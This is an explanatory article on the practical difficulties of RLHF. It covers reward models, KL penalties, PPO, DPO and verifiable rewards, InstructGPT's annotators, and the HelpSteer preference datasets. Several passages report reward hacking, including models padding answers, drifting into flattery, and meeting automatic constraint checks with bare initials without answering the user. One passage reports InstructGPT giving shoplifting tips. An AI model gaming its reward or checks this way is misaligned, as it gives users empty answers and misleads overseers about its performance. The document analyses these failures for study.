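# Practical difficulties of reinforcement learning from human feedback

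## How the training works and where it depends on judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. Later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. ChatGPT came out later that year and made the method famous.

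Developers use RLHF because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. Most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive, and RLHF turns thousands of such choices into a number that a computer can maximise. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but people have to make harder decisions throughout the process, such as whose choices to collect and how much tone should count against accuracy. These decisions affect every response the model gives.

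### Examples first, then comparisons

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues a text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this early stage, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, federal money for faith-based organisations and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

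The first step towards that second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators, who are paid by developers to write or judge responses, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT's SFT used about 13,000 prompts. The examples need not come from people any more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty ChatGPT update, mentions ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

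Somebody has to choose the prompts, pick the writers, and decide what a good answer looks like and when to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by error on held-out examples. Overfitting is the usual cue to end training, but they made sixteen passes because human ratings kept improving.

Imitation shows a model what to write but never what to avoid, so comparisons are used to teach it the latter. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and an annotator marks which of two is better, forming a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, since ranking nine yields 36 pairs in one sitting. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, however, so they are less useful than the same number of independent comparisons. When the researchers shuffled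 them into the data as if they were independent, the next stage of training overfitted after one pass. They then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one item.

Judging responses may be easier than writing them, but it can still be hard. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different leading model, and asks which is better. Reasonable people will disagree. Annotators also rarely wrote the prompt themselves, so they have to guess what the person who did wanted. Written instructions settle some doubtful cases, such as whether a full answer to a risky request should rank above a polite refusal, and whoever writes those instructions is deciding how the finished model will behave.

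The team must also decide what to do when annotators disagree. Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and seven choose A. The team can record the majority choice as though everyone had agreed, discard the pair as unclear, or keep all ten votes. These options lead to different reward models, as the formula in the next stage shows.

### Turning choices into one number

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of predicting the next token. Developers usually make it from the SFT model. It can be much smaller than the model whose outputs it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save computation and because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

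To fit the scores to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers one item to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that A wins. Training aims to minimise the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the response the annotator chose. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training moves the two scores closer together and, over enough such pairs, raises B's score above A's.

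The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, as Lambert points out. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the annotators' own written examples averaged zero.

In the earlier example of ten annotators, if the team keeps all ten votes, the loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. If the team instead records a unanimous win for A, the loss keeps falling however far apart the scores move. Keeping the votes seems more honest, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one underlying strength, which people perceive with some noise. It therefore treats three annotators with a settled and reasonable taste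 for B the same as three who were not paying attention.

The reward model also has to combine tone, length, accuracy and safety into a single score, because reinforcement learning uses that score to determine which of any two responses to make more likely. Preference pairs give little guidance on how to weigh these qualities. If an annotator prefers a warm response with a small error to a correct but curt one, the pair records the choice but not the reason. Over many pairs, the reward model can separate some of the causes, but where longer answers also tend to be more accurate, it attributes to length some of the preference that is due to accuracy. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score through a feature that the reward model rewards but nobody wants.

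A single scale also sets how much a strength in one quality offsets a flaw in another. If a friendly opening adds half a point and a minor factual error subtracts half a point, the two cancel out, even though no one on the team agreed to that trade-off. Safety fits this scheme worst, because many people would say that no amount of charm makes up for dangerous instructions, but adding up points allows enough charm to offset them.

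One response is to split the score into named criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model check each one. People can inspect the criteria, but the results still have to be combined into one number, and the rubric can leave things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A stronger checker did not remove this disagreement. The gains were mostly on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as completeness.

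Developers often set the weights by hunch. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and program-based checks by fixed rules. The weight of the overall score shrinks during training because the researchers expected it to help most early on. They acknowledge that they did not systematically test other schedules and that their rules do not settle severe disagreements between the sources. OpenAI faces the same problem on a larger scale with ChatGPT, whose reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The company calls the choice of signals a difficult question.

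### Raising the score without wrecking the model

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy, which is the language model itself. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm used the score to adjust the policy. No annotator checked the scores before they were used, so a mistaken score could affect the model directly.

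That is why the objective has two parts. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The expected reward is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the SFT model. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's current probability and its starting probability, then averaging over the responses that the policy writes. A response that has become ten times more likely contributes about 2.3 to this average, and if no probabilities have changed, the divergence is zero. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

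Lambert derives the best policy for a given β, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose only two responses are possible, equally likely at the start, with the scores 1.2 and 0.4 from before. The policy then gives the higher-scoring response 99.97% of the time with β at 0.1, 69% with β at 1, and 52% with β at 10. With β at 10, the annotators' work has hardly changed anything, and the faults of the starting model remain.

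A small β works well if the response's score of 1.2 reflects its quality. If the score comes from some quirk of the reward model, nearly every user now gets a response with that quirk. Over-optimisation is training past the point where higher scores go with worse responses. Severe cases are easy to spot. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, large numbers of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches a badly wrong answer.

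Milder cases are harder to see, and the penalty only partly protects against them. It measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of quality, so it penalises a useful correction as much as an equally large drift into flattery. The penalty is largest when the policy favours text that the starting model found very improbable, such as gibberish. Compliments to the user are not that unlikely, so a policy can probably move some way towards flattery with little penalty. No formula gives the right β, so teams try different values, read the responses and choose.

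### Three ways to use the preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains the policy on responses it has just generated. It raises the probability of tokens in responses that score better than expected, lowers it for tokens in responses that score worse, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The usual set-up is computationally demanding because it runs four models, namely the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and a model that estimates the expected score.

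Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or a loop of fresh responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. A short derivation from the objective above shows that the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) says DPO was motivated by the complexity, computing requirements and frequent instability of the older pipeline. In its basic form, DPO does not let the policy practise on its current mistakes, because the responses in the pairs are fixed beforehand.

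Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so producing one answer takes n generations plus the scoring. When developers then train the policy on the selected responses, the method is called rejection sampling.

The choice among these methods affects cost and stability more than it affects dependence on judgement. Best-of-n can be no better than its scorer. DPO has no separate scorer to examine, but the model can still learn unwanted habits. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team building a company's in-house model that tried DPO to make the model follow explicit constraints on its answers. The model did not follow them any better, and its average response grew about one and a half times longer.

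### Answers that a program can check

That team then switched to a different kind of reward, as have many others. For some tasks, a program can score the output by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for models that reason at length and for agents.

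RLVR has not replaced preference training. Lambert divides current practice into SFT, which teaches the format of an answer, preference training, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR, which improves performance where answers can be checked. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with all three in that order and reports that each stage brought gains. Reinforcement learning also achieved more after DPO, the preference-training stage, than directly after SFT. These results come from one model family, and the paper notes that most recent open reasoning models skip at least one of the stages, but they are a reason to doubt that checkable answers make preference data redundant.

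A team's choice of method depends largely on the kind of prompts it has. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in that training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not need a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for images and text that was trained on a mixture of prompts. Its developers used correctness checks where a true answer existed and a learned preference model, with added penalties, for open-ended writing. For general visual tasks, another language model decided whether the answer was right, so even the correctness checks were not all mechanical. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making the task checkable if at all possible and accepting a learned reward for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly cannot be checked.

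Programs that check responses are more consistent than reward models, but a policy can still hack them. When the team with the in-house model rewarded it for passing automatic checks on its constraints, measured obedience rose quickly and the responses got shorter. In one case the instructions called for certain initials, and the model gave the initials without answering the user's question. The checks tested the constraint correctly, but none tested usefulness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an outcome does not settle what to reward or by how much, and that a developer may still want to reward style, consistency or length.

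### When to stop and what to release

Developers cannot use the training score to judge when a model is ready, because the model was trained to raise that score, so they use other evidence. An offline evaluation tests the model on fixed prompts before it reaches users. It is easy to repeat, but it can find only the faults that someone thought to write prompts for. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares what they do. This shows more about how the model performs in real use, but the result depends on which reactions the company counts.

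In May 2025, OpenAI described how it tested ChatGPT models before launch. It ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small A/B test then measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures can conflict, and people then have to decide which to trust. The company had also decided in advance which failures could stop a launch. Failing a safety evaluation could, but tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress, and personality faults were not yet a formal reason to hold a model back.

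## InstructGPT: forty contractors and their instructions

Companies rarely show outsiders what they tell their annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published its labelling instructions in full, along with its hiring tests and a survey of the people it hired. The instructions later went offline, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it on his textbook's website.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses for sensitive content, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items. They also compared each candidate's ranking of several responses with their own. Candidates then wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates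 said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot offensive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that would notice a wide range of insults but could not legally hire by demographic group. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average grade of 6, though the researchers used their judgement in the final choice.

OpenAI chose its annotators partly because they thought like the people who hired them, though they did not much resemble those people otherwise. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could talk to the annotators constantly, and they answered the annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

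### What the annotators had to put first

For each prompt, an annotator rated every response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or contained violent content. The annotator then ranked the responses from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped them before training the reward model. At first, the researchers also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful". Annotators had to guess how a customer would use the text to answer this, so the researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

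Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and the researchers changed which they prioritized. They had annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because these were what they really cared about. They had not prioritized these in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Different applications need different refusals, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. The researchers left this problem for later work.

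The evaluation instructions include a rule for cases where helpfulness conflicts with truthfulness or harmlessness. Annotators should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless response. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan. In borderline cases, they should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The rule is sensible, but annotators must decide for themselves what counts as "much" or "slightly".

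OpenAI had therefore trained the model under one order of priorities and graded it under another, and the training order shows in the model's answers. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of practical tips. The researchers attribute this to the priority on helpfulness. Another instruction told annotators to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). The researchers suspect that annotators came to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The prompts were hand-picked and the explanation for the hedging is a guess, but it is plausible that a reasonable instruction produced this silly answer.

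### People liked it better and some scores fell

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

But scores on several public benchmarks fell. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on prompts without worked examples. F1 and BLEU measure how much a model's words overlap with a reference answer or translation, and higher scores are better throughout the table.

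| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pre-training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), calls such losses an "alignment tax" and raises the concern that developers will not adopt a technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. But on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, PPO alone raised accuracy from 56% to 70%.

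The last column of the table shows the remedy. During PPO, the researchers also trained the model to predict samples of the text that GPT-3 had originally learned from, which added a term to the objective from the previous section:

expected reward − β × KL divergence + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

The coefficient γ sets how strongly the pre-training data influences the model. The researchers settled on 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for every response the policy wrote in training, which doubled the training time. Mixing in this data recovered about 78% of the performance lost on SQuADv2, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP, while HellaSwag ended above its starting point. With worked examples in the prompt, the loss on DROP was smaller and about three quarters of it was recovered, so the remaining loss depends on how the model is prompted. Adding the pre-training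 data hardly changed annotators' preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried simply strengthening the KL penalty, which already holds the model near its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom require. Pre-training text covers a much wider range.

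It also contains things that nobody wants the model to relearn. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 75% of answers were both true and informative after PPO alone, compared with 69% with the mix and 25% for GPT-3. An automatic scorer produced these figures and, according to the paper's acknowledgements, overstated PPO's gains, so the real harm from the mix may be smaller.

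The lost points probably mattered little to most of OpenAI's customers. Benchmarks mostly test question answering and classification, which made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. Training on academic tasks was clearly a poor way to make a model that customers would like. But a customer who used the model to pull answers out of documents could well have noticed a drop of 20 points on SQuADv2, and there were too few such customers to change an average preference score much.

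### How far the annotators agreed

The people who provided all of these preferences often disagreed with each other. Two training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two responses at random.

To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, OpenAI hired a second group of annotators through the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. These held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators from the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out.

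A drop of under three points suggests that the reward model had learned something these annotators shared. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because the held-out group came from the same labour market and worked for the same client. OpenAI acknowledged the need for more study of broader groups of users and of questions on which people disagree.

The held-out annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened annotators did, even though the screening test selected people partly for agreement. The held-out annotators' work may have been easier, since the better response would often have been obvious if they mostly compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT. Unless both groups judged the same pairs, comparing the two rates is not enough to tell whether screening helped.

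### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can appear to do. Suppose that one response in every pair really is better and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick the better response, which has probability p², or if both pick the worse one, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

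An agreement rate of 0.726 gives p ≈ 0.84. (The equation's other solution, 0.16, would mean that annotators usually pick the worse response.) A perfect reward model, which always gives the better response the higher score, would match an annotator's label only when the annotator was right, or 84% of the time. No other reward model would do better on average, because a particular annotator's mistakes can't be predicted from the two responses.

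The reward model matched the annotator's choice 72.4% of the time, which is below this ceiling but almost exactly as often as a second annotator would have. Under the same assumptions, the reward model picked the better response about 83% of the time.

The ceiling limits the reward model's measured accuracy, not its actual judgement. Independent labelling errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can in principle judge better than any of its annotators and still score no more than 84% against their single labels. More votes on each pair would raise the ceiling, but OpenAI paid for only one on most of the InstructGPT comparisons. If each annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, a majority of three would pick it about 93% of the time.

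The derivation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is surely false. At the opposite extreme, 45% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and the other 55% are toss-ups. Annotators would then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again comes to about 73%, and the best possible reward model would score the same. Real data should fall between these extremes. The InstructGPT reward model, at 72.4%, therefore had between 0 and 11 points left to gain, and the agreement rate alone cannot show how many. To find out, a team has to collect several labels on the same pairs and see which ones annotators disagree on.

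The independence assumption can also fail. If all the annotators are biased toward confident prose, they will agree with each other while picking the worse response. The reward model can learn that bias and predict their labels very well, but p no longer measures how often an annotator is right.

The assumption that one response is really better may be the weakest. Suppose half of the annotators prefer brief answers and the other half prefer detailed ones. A reward model given only the prompt and the responses cannot do better than chance on pairs that differ in length. If its input also included the annotator's identity, it could predict every choice and exceed the apparent ceiling on accuracy, because the disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error.

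### What the annotators were for

Whether to treat disagreement as error depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, annotators answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule any answer they think is wrong. Under evidence, annotators know something the designers do not, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive, so designers who ignore them lose information. Under authority, the annotators' choices bind the designers because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, drawn from the public at random or as a representative sample, to which the designers have agreed to hand over the decision.

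Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues more or less say so too. They write that the model is aligned to their own preferences as researchers, through the instructions they wrote and the questions they answered. On this reading, most of the programme makes sense. Researchers should hire people who agree with them and check the work against their own labels. They can rank helpfulness first in training and last in evaluation. One label per comparison may be enough, since disagreement is only noise around the designers' view.

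Designers may not have a single view. The paper reports that in an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT annotators did. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a candidate could not have agreed with the researchers much more often than the researchers agreed among themselves.

If the annotators' job is to supply evidence about facts, OpenAI should have hired them for their knowledge. Pharmacists should judge answers about drugs, whether or not they share the researchers' taste. Agreement among experts is then a useful check, and a rate of 73% would be worryingly low. The rise from 84% to 93% with three votes suggests that a majority vote is a reasonable way to combine their answers, provided that the experts do not share the same mistakes.

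Measuring what a community likes requires almost the opposite approach. The team needs a sample that resembles the community, and it should train the reward model on the split of votes instead of a single winner. The 75% cut-off would be harmful here because it removes the people whose dissent the survey is supposed to record. Low agreement would indicate that the public is divided.

Treating annotators as an authority places the most demands on designers. They must choose annotators at random or as a representative sample, since that is what gives annotators the right to decide, and they cannot then test them against the company's answers or overrule them. Nor can they use agreement between annotators to measure quality, because annotators, like legislators, can disagree and still be doing their job. Designers must also combine the votes fairly. Majority rule is the usual starting point,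 but a minority with settled tastes could lose every vote. InstructGPT falls far short of these conditions, and OpenAI states in the paper that it does not claim its researchers, annotators or customers are the right source of preferences.

Coyne also finds places where the programme mixes the roles. He thinks the screening for sensitive speech, including the candidates' assessment of their own abilities, belongs to an evidence programme. He seems right about the self-assessment, but this is doubtful for the flagging test, which scored candidates against the researchers' own labels. His complaint about the instructions is stronger. An annotator told to judge whether a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of some community. The advice for borderline cases adds to the confusion because annotators must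 consider which response they would rather receive.

Coyne suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. But all 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Perhaps each had a clear but different idea of the task.

He proposes splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For InstructGPT, that might have meant experts for factual accuracy, a representative sample of the public for offensiveness, and trained contractors for company policy. OpenAI would have had to recruit and check three groups instead of one, then decide how much weight to give an expert's correction relative to the public's taste.

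## HelpSteer: buying, checking and cleaning preference data

OpenAI could answer its forty contractors' questions in a chat room, but many teams now buy preference data from a vendor, which recruits and manages annotators the team may never meet. Few of these teams publish the data they buy. Lambert names the HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples of human preference data released with an account of how it was collected. Overlapping teams at NVIDIA, led by Zhilin Wang, documented HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024 and HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025.

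### Six weeks and half a million dollars

Lambert's 2026 lecture puts a typical contract at about $500,000, but *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, calls that a smaller contract, so the figure is only a rough guide. His example contract runs for about six weeks, with a batch of labels arriving each week. The team and the vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want, and the team throws away much of the data from that period. The team hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five.

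That schedule works only if the team already has a training recipe, because it has to train on each batch quickly, evaluate the result and tell the vendor what to change. A team that is still building its pipeline can't do this, but the contract keeps running, and by the last weeks the team may be paying people to compare responses from a model it has no confidence in. Unused data also becomes less useful over time, because models respond differently and the best comparisons use responses from the model in training or a closely related one. Postponing delivery is hard because vendors book their annotators weeks ahead. Lambert thinks teams have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

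Buyers have less power than these sums suggest. Vendors are short of good annotators and favour customers who are famous or have large budgets. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little preference data is public.

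NVIDIA also had to get the rights to use the responses, because many model providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. It took users' prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations but replaced the chatbots' replies with responses from other models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA signed an agreement with Mistral before releasing responses from two of Mistral's models.

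### Who judged, and on what scale

For the first of the three datasets, Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) excluded non-English prompts and prompts containing code because these annotators could not judge them. Annotators saw two responses to each prompt and scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored every response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The original HelpSteer dataset had used one annotator per response.

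The same project also collected direct comparisons, published four months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or marked both responses as invalid. The researchers left out zero to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, whereas OpenAI had encouraged ties. Annotators also justified each choice in writing. The comparisons picked up differences that the separate scores missed. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

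*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to specialist work, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI's annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts and software experience to judge code. A second vendor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. The guidelines told all annotators to skip unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

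### How cleaning raises agreement

All three papers measure inter-annotator agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores for the same item) / (average squared gap between scores paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and random scoring gives about 0. The formula squares the gaps between scores, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

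Annotators' agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was initially κ = 0.465. The researchers and Scale AI clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as whether a response must be coherent with earlier turns. At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI also removed work by annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three closest of up to five annotations per item. Together these steps raised κ to 0.706. Dropping the tenth of items on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

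Clearer instructions probably improved people's judgement. But removing dissenters also raises κ, even if nobody judges better, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

The comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference show how large the second effect can be. Raw agreement (κ) was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each item and dropped items where those three still spanned more than two points, which raised κ to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of items whose average rating rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878.

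Random ratings would have produced nearly the same figures after filtering. If three annotators each picked one of the six scores at random, 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations would span two points or less. Within those 60, the average squared gap between annotators is about 1.5, compared with 8.6 for scores paired at random across items, so κ is 0.83. Dropping the combinations that average out near zero raises it to 0.86. The raw κ of 0.489 is therefore much better evidence that the annotators were paying attention. HelpSteer3-Preference's κ of 0.890 was calculated after similar filtering, so the same caution applies.

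### What the cleaned data achieved

Each score in the table is the percentage of test pairs for which a reward model rated the better response higher, averaged over categories. The three benchmarks differ in difficulty, so scores on one can't be compared with scores on another.

| Dataset | Size after cleaning | Final κ | Best scores for a standard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two rated responses each | 0.791 (helpfulness) | RewardBench 92.0 |
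| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs | 0.878 | RewardBench 94.1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs, including ties | 0.890 | RM-Bench 82.4, JudgeBench 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, a small dataset, compared with 73.9 with HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of more than 160,000 comparisons) and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer. The improvement over the original can't be credited to cleaning alone, because HelpSteer2 also used responses from stronger models.

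The graded scale also helped. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. The written justifications were less useful for training. A judge model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one that learned only the verdict scored 90.0. The justifications may still be worth paying for, since they show the buyer what annotators were thinking.

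### One item with a 3–2 split

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B and give ratings of −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour A. Suppose also that the reward model already scores A one point higher than B.

A majority vote records the 3–2 split as a win for A, just as it would a 5–0 vote, so training widens the gap between the scores. A soft label records 60% for A, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.41, so training narrows it. The soft label keeps the most information about the vote, but with only five voters, 60% is a very rough estimate of what a larger group would choose. Discarding the item avoids a doubtful label but wastes five people's work, and a team that does this often will have few close calls left in its data.

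The HelpSteer procedure keeps the three closest ratings, −2, −1 and −1, and drops the two dissenting ones. The average of the three rounds to −1, so the item goes into the dataset as "A is slightly better" with three annotators on the same side. The rule against wide spreads can never remove an item with five valid ratings. The scale has no zero, so at least three ratings must fall on one side, where they can't be more than two points apart. According to NVIDIA, each HelpSteer3 record contains up to three individual scores with reasons, so someone who downloads it can't recover the two dropped ratings in a case like this.

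Weighting by reliability can reverse the result. Imagine that earlier work suggests the three who chose A are right 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 85% of the time. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the annotators' errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are

(0.60/0.40)³ × (0.15/0.85)² ≈ 0.105

That gives A a probability of just under 10%, so the minority's choice wins. This is a good outcome if the two people in the minority are pharmacists and the question is about a drug, but it is hard to say what "right 85% of the time" could mean when the question is which poem is nicer.

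### A trial of reliability weighting

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method estimates how often each annotator answers A, B or "tie" for each possible true answer. It starts with provisional estimates, infers the likely true answers, uses those to re-estimate the annotators' reliability, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. It drops items whose most likely answer is a tie.

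The remaining pairs then receive weights for training. The method calculates the split between A and B with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability, and takes the entropy H of that split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is

½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. Contested pairs that survive the first stage therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

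The researchers applied the method to DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO, using two base models and two datasets. The datasets were MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified annotators, and a HelpSteer2 collection of 11,824 pairs that keeps annotators' disagreements. The researchers evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers.

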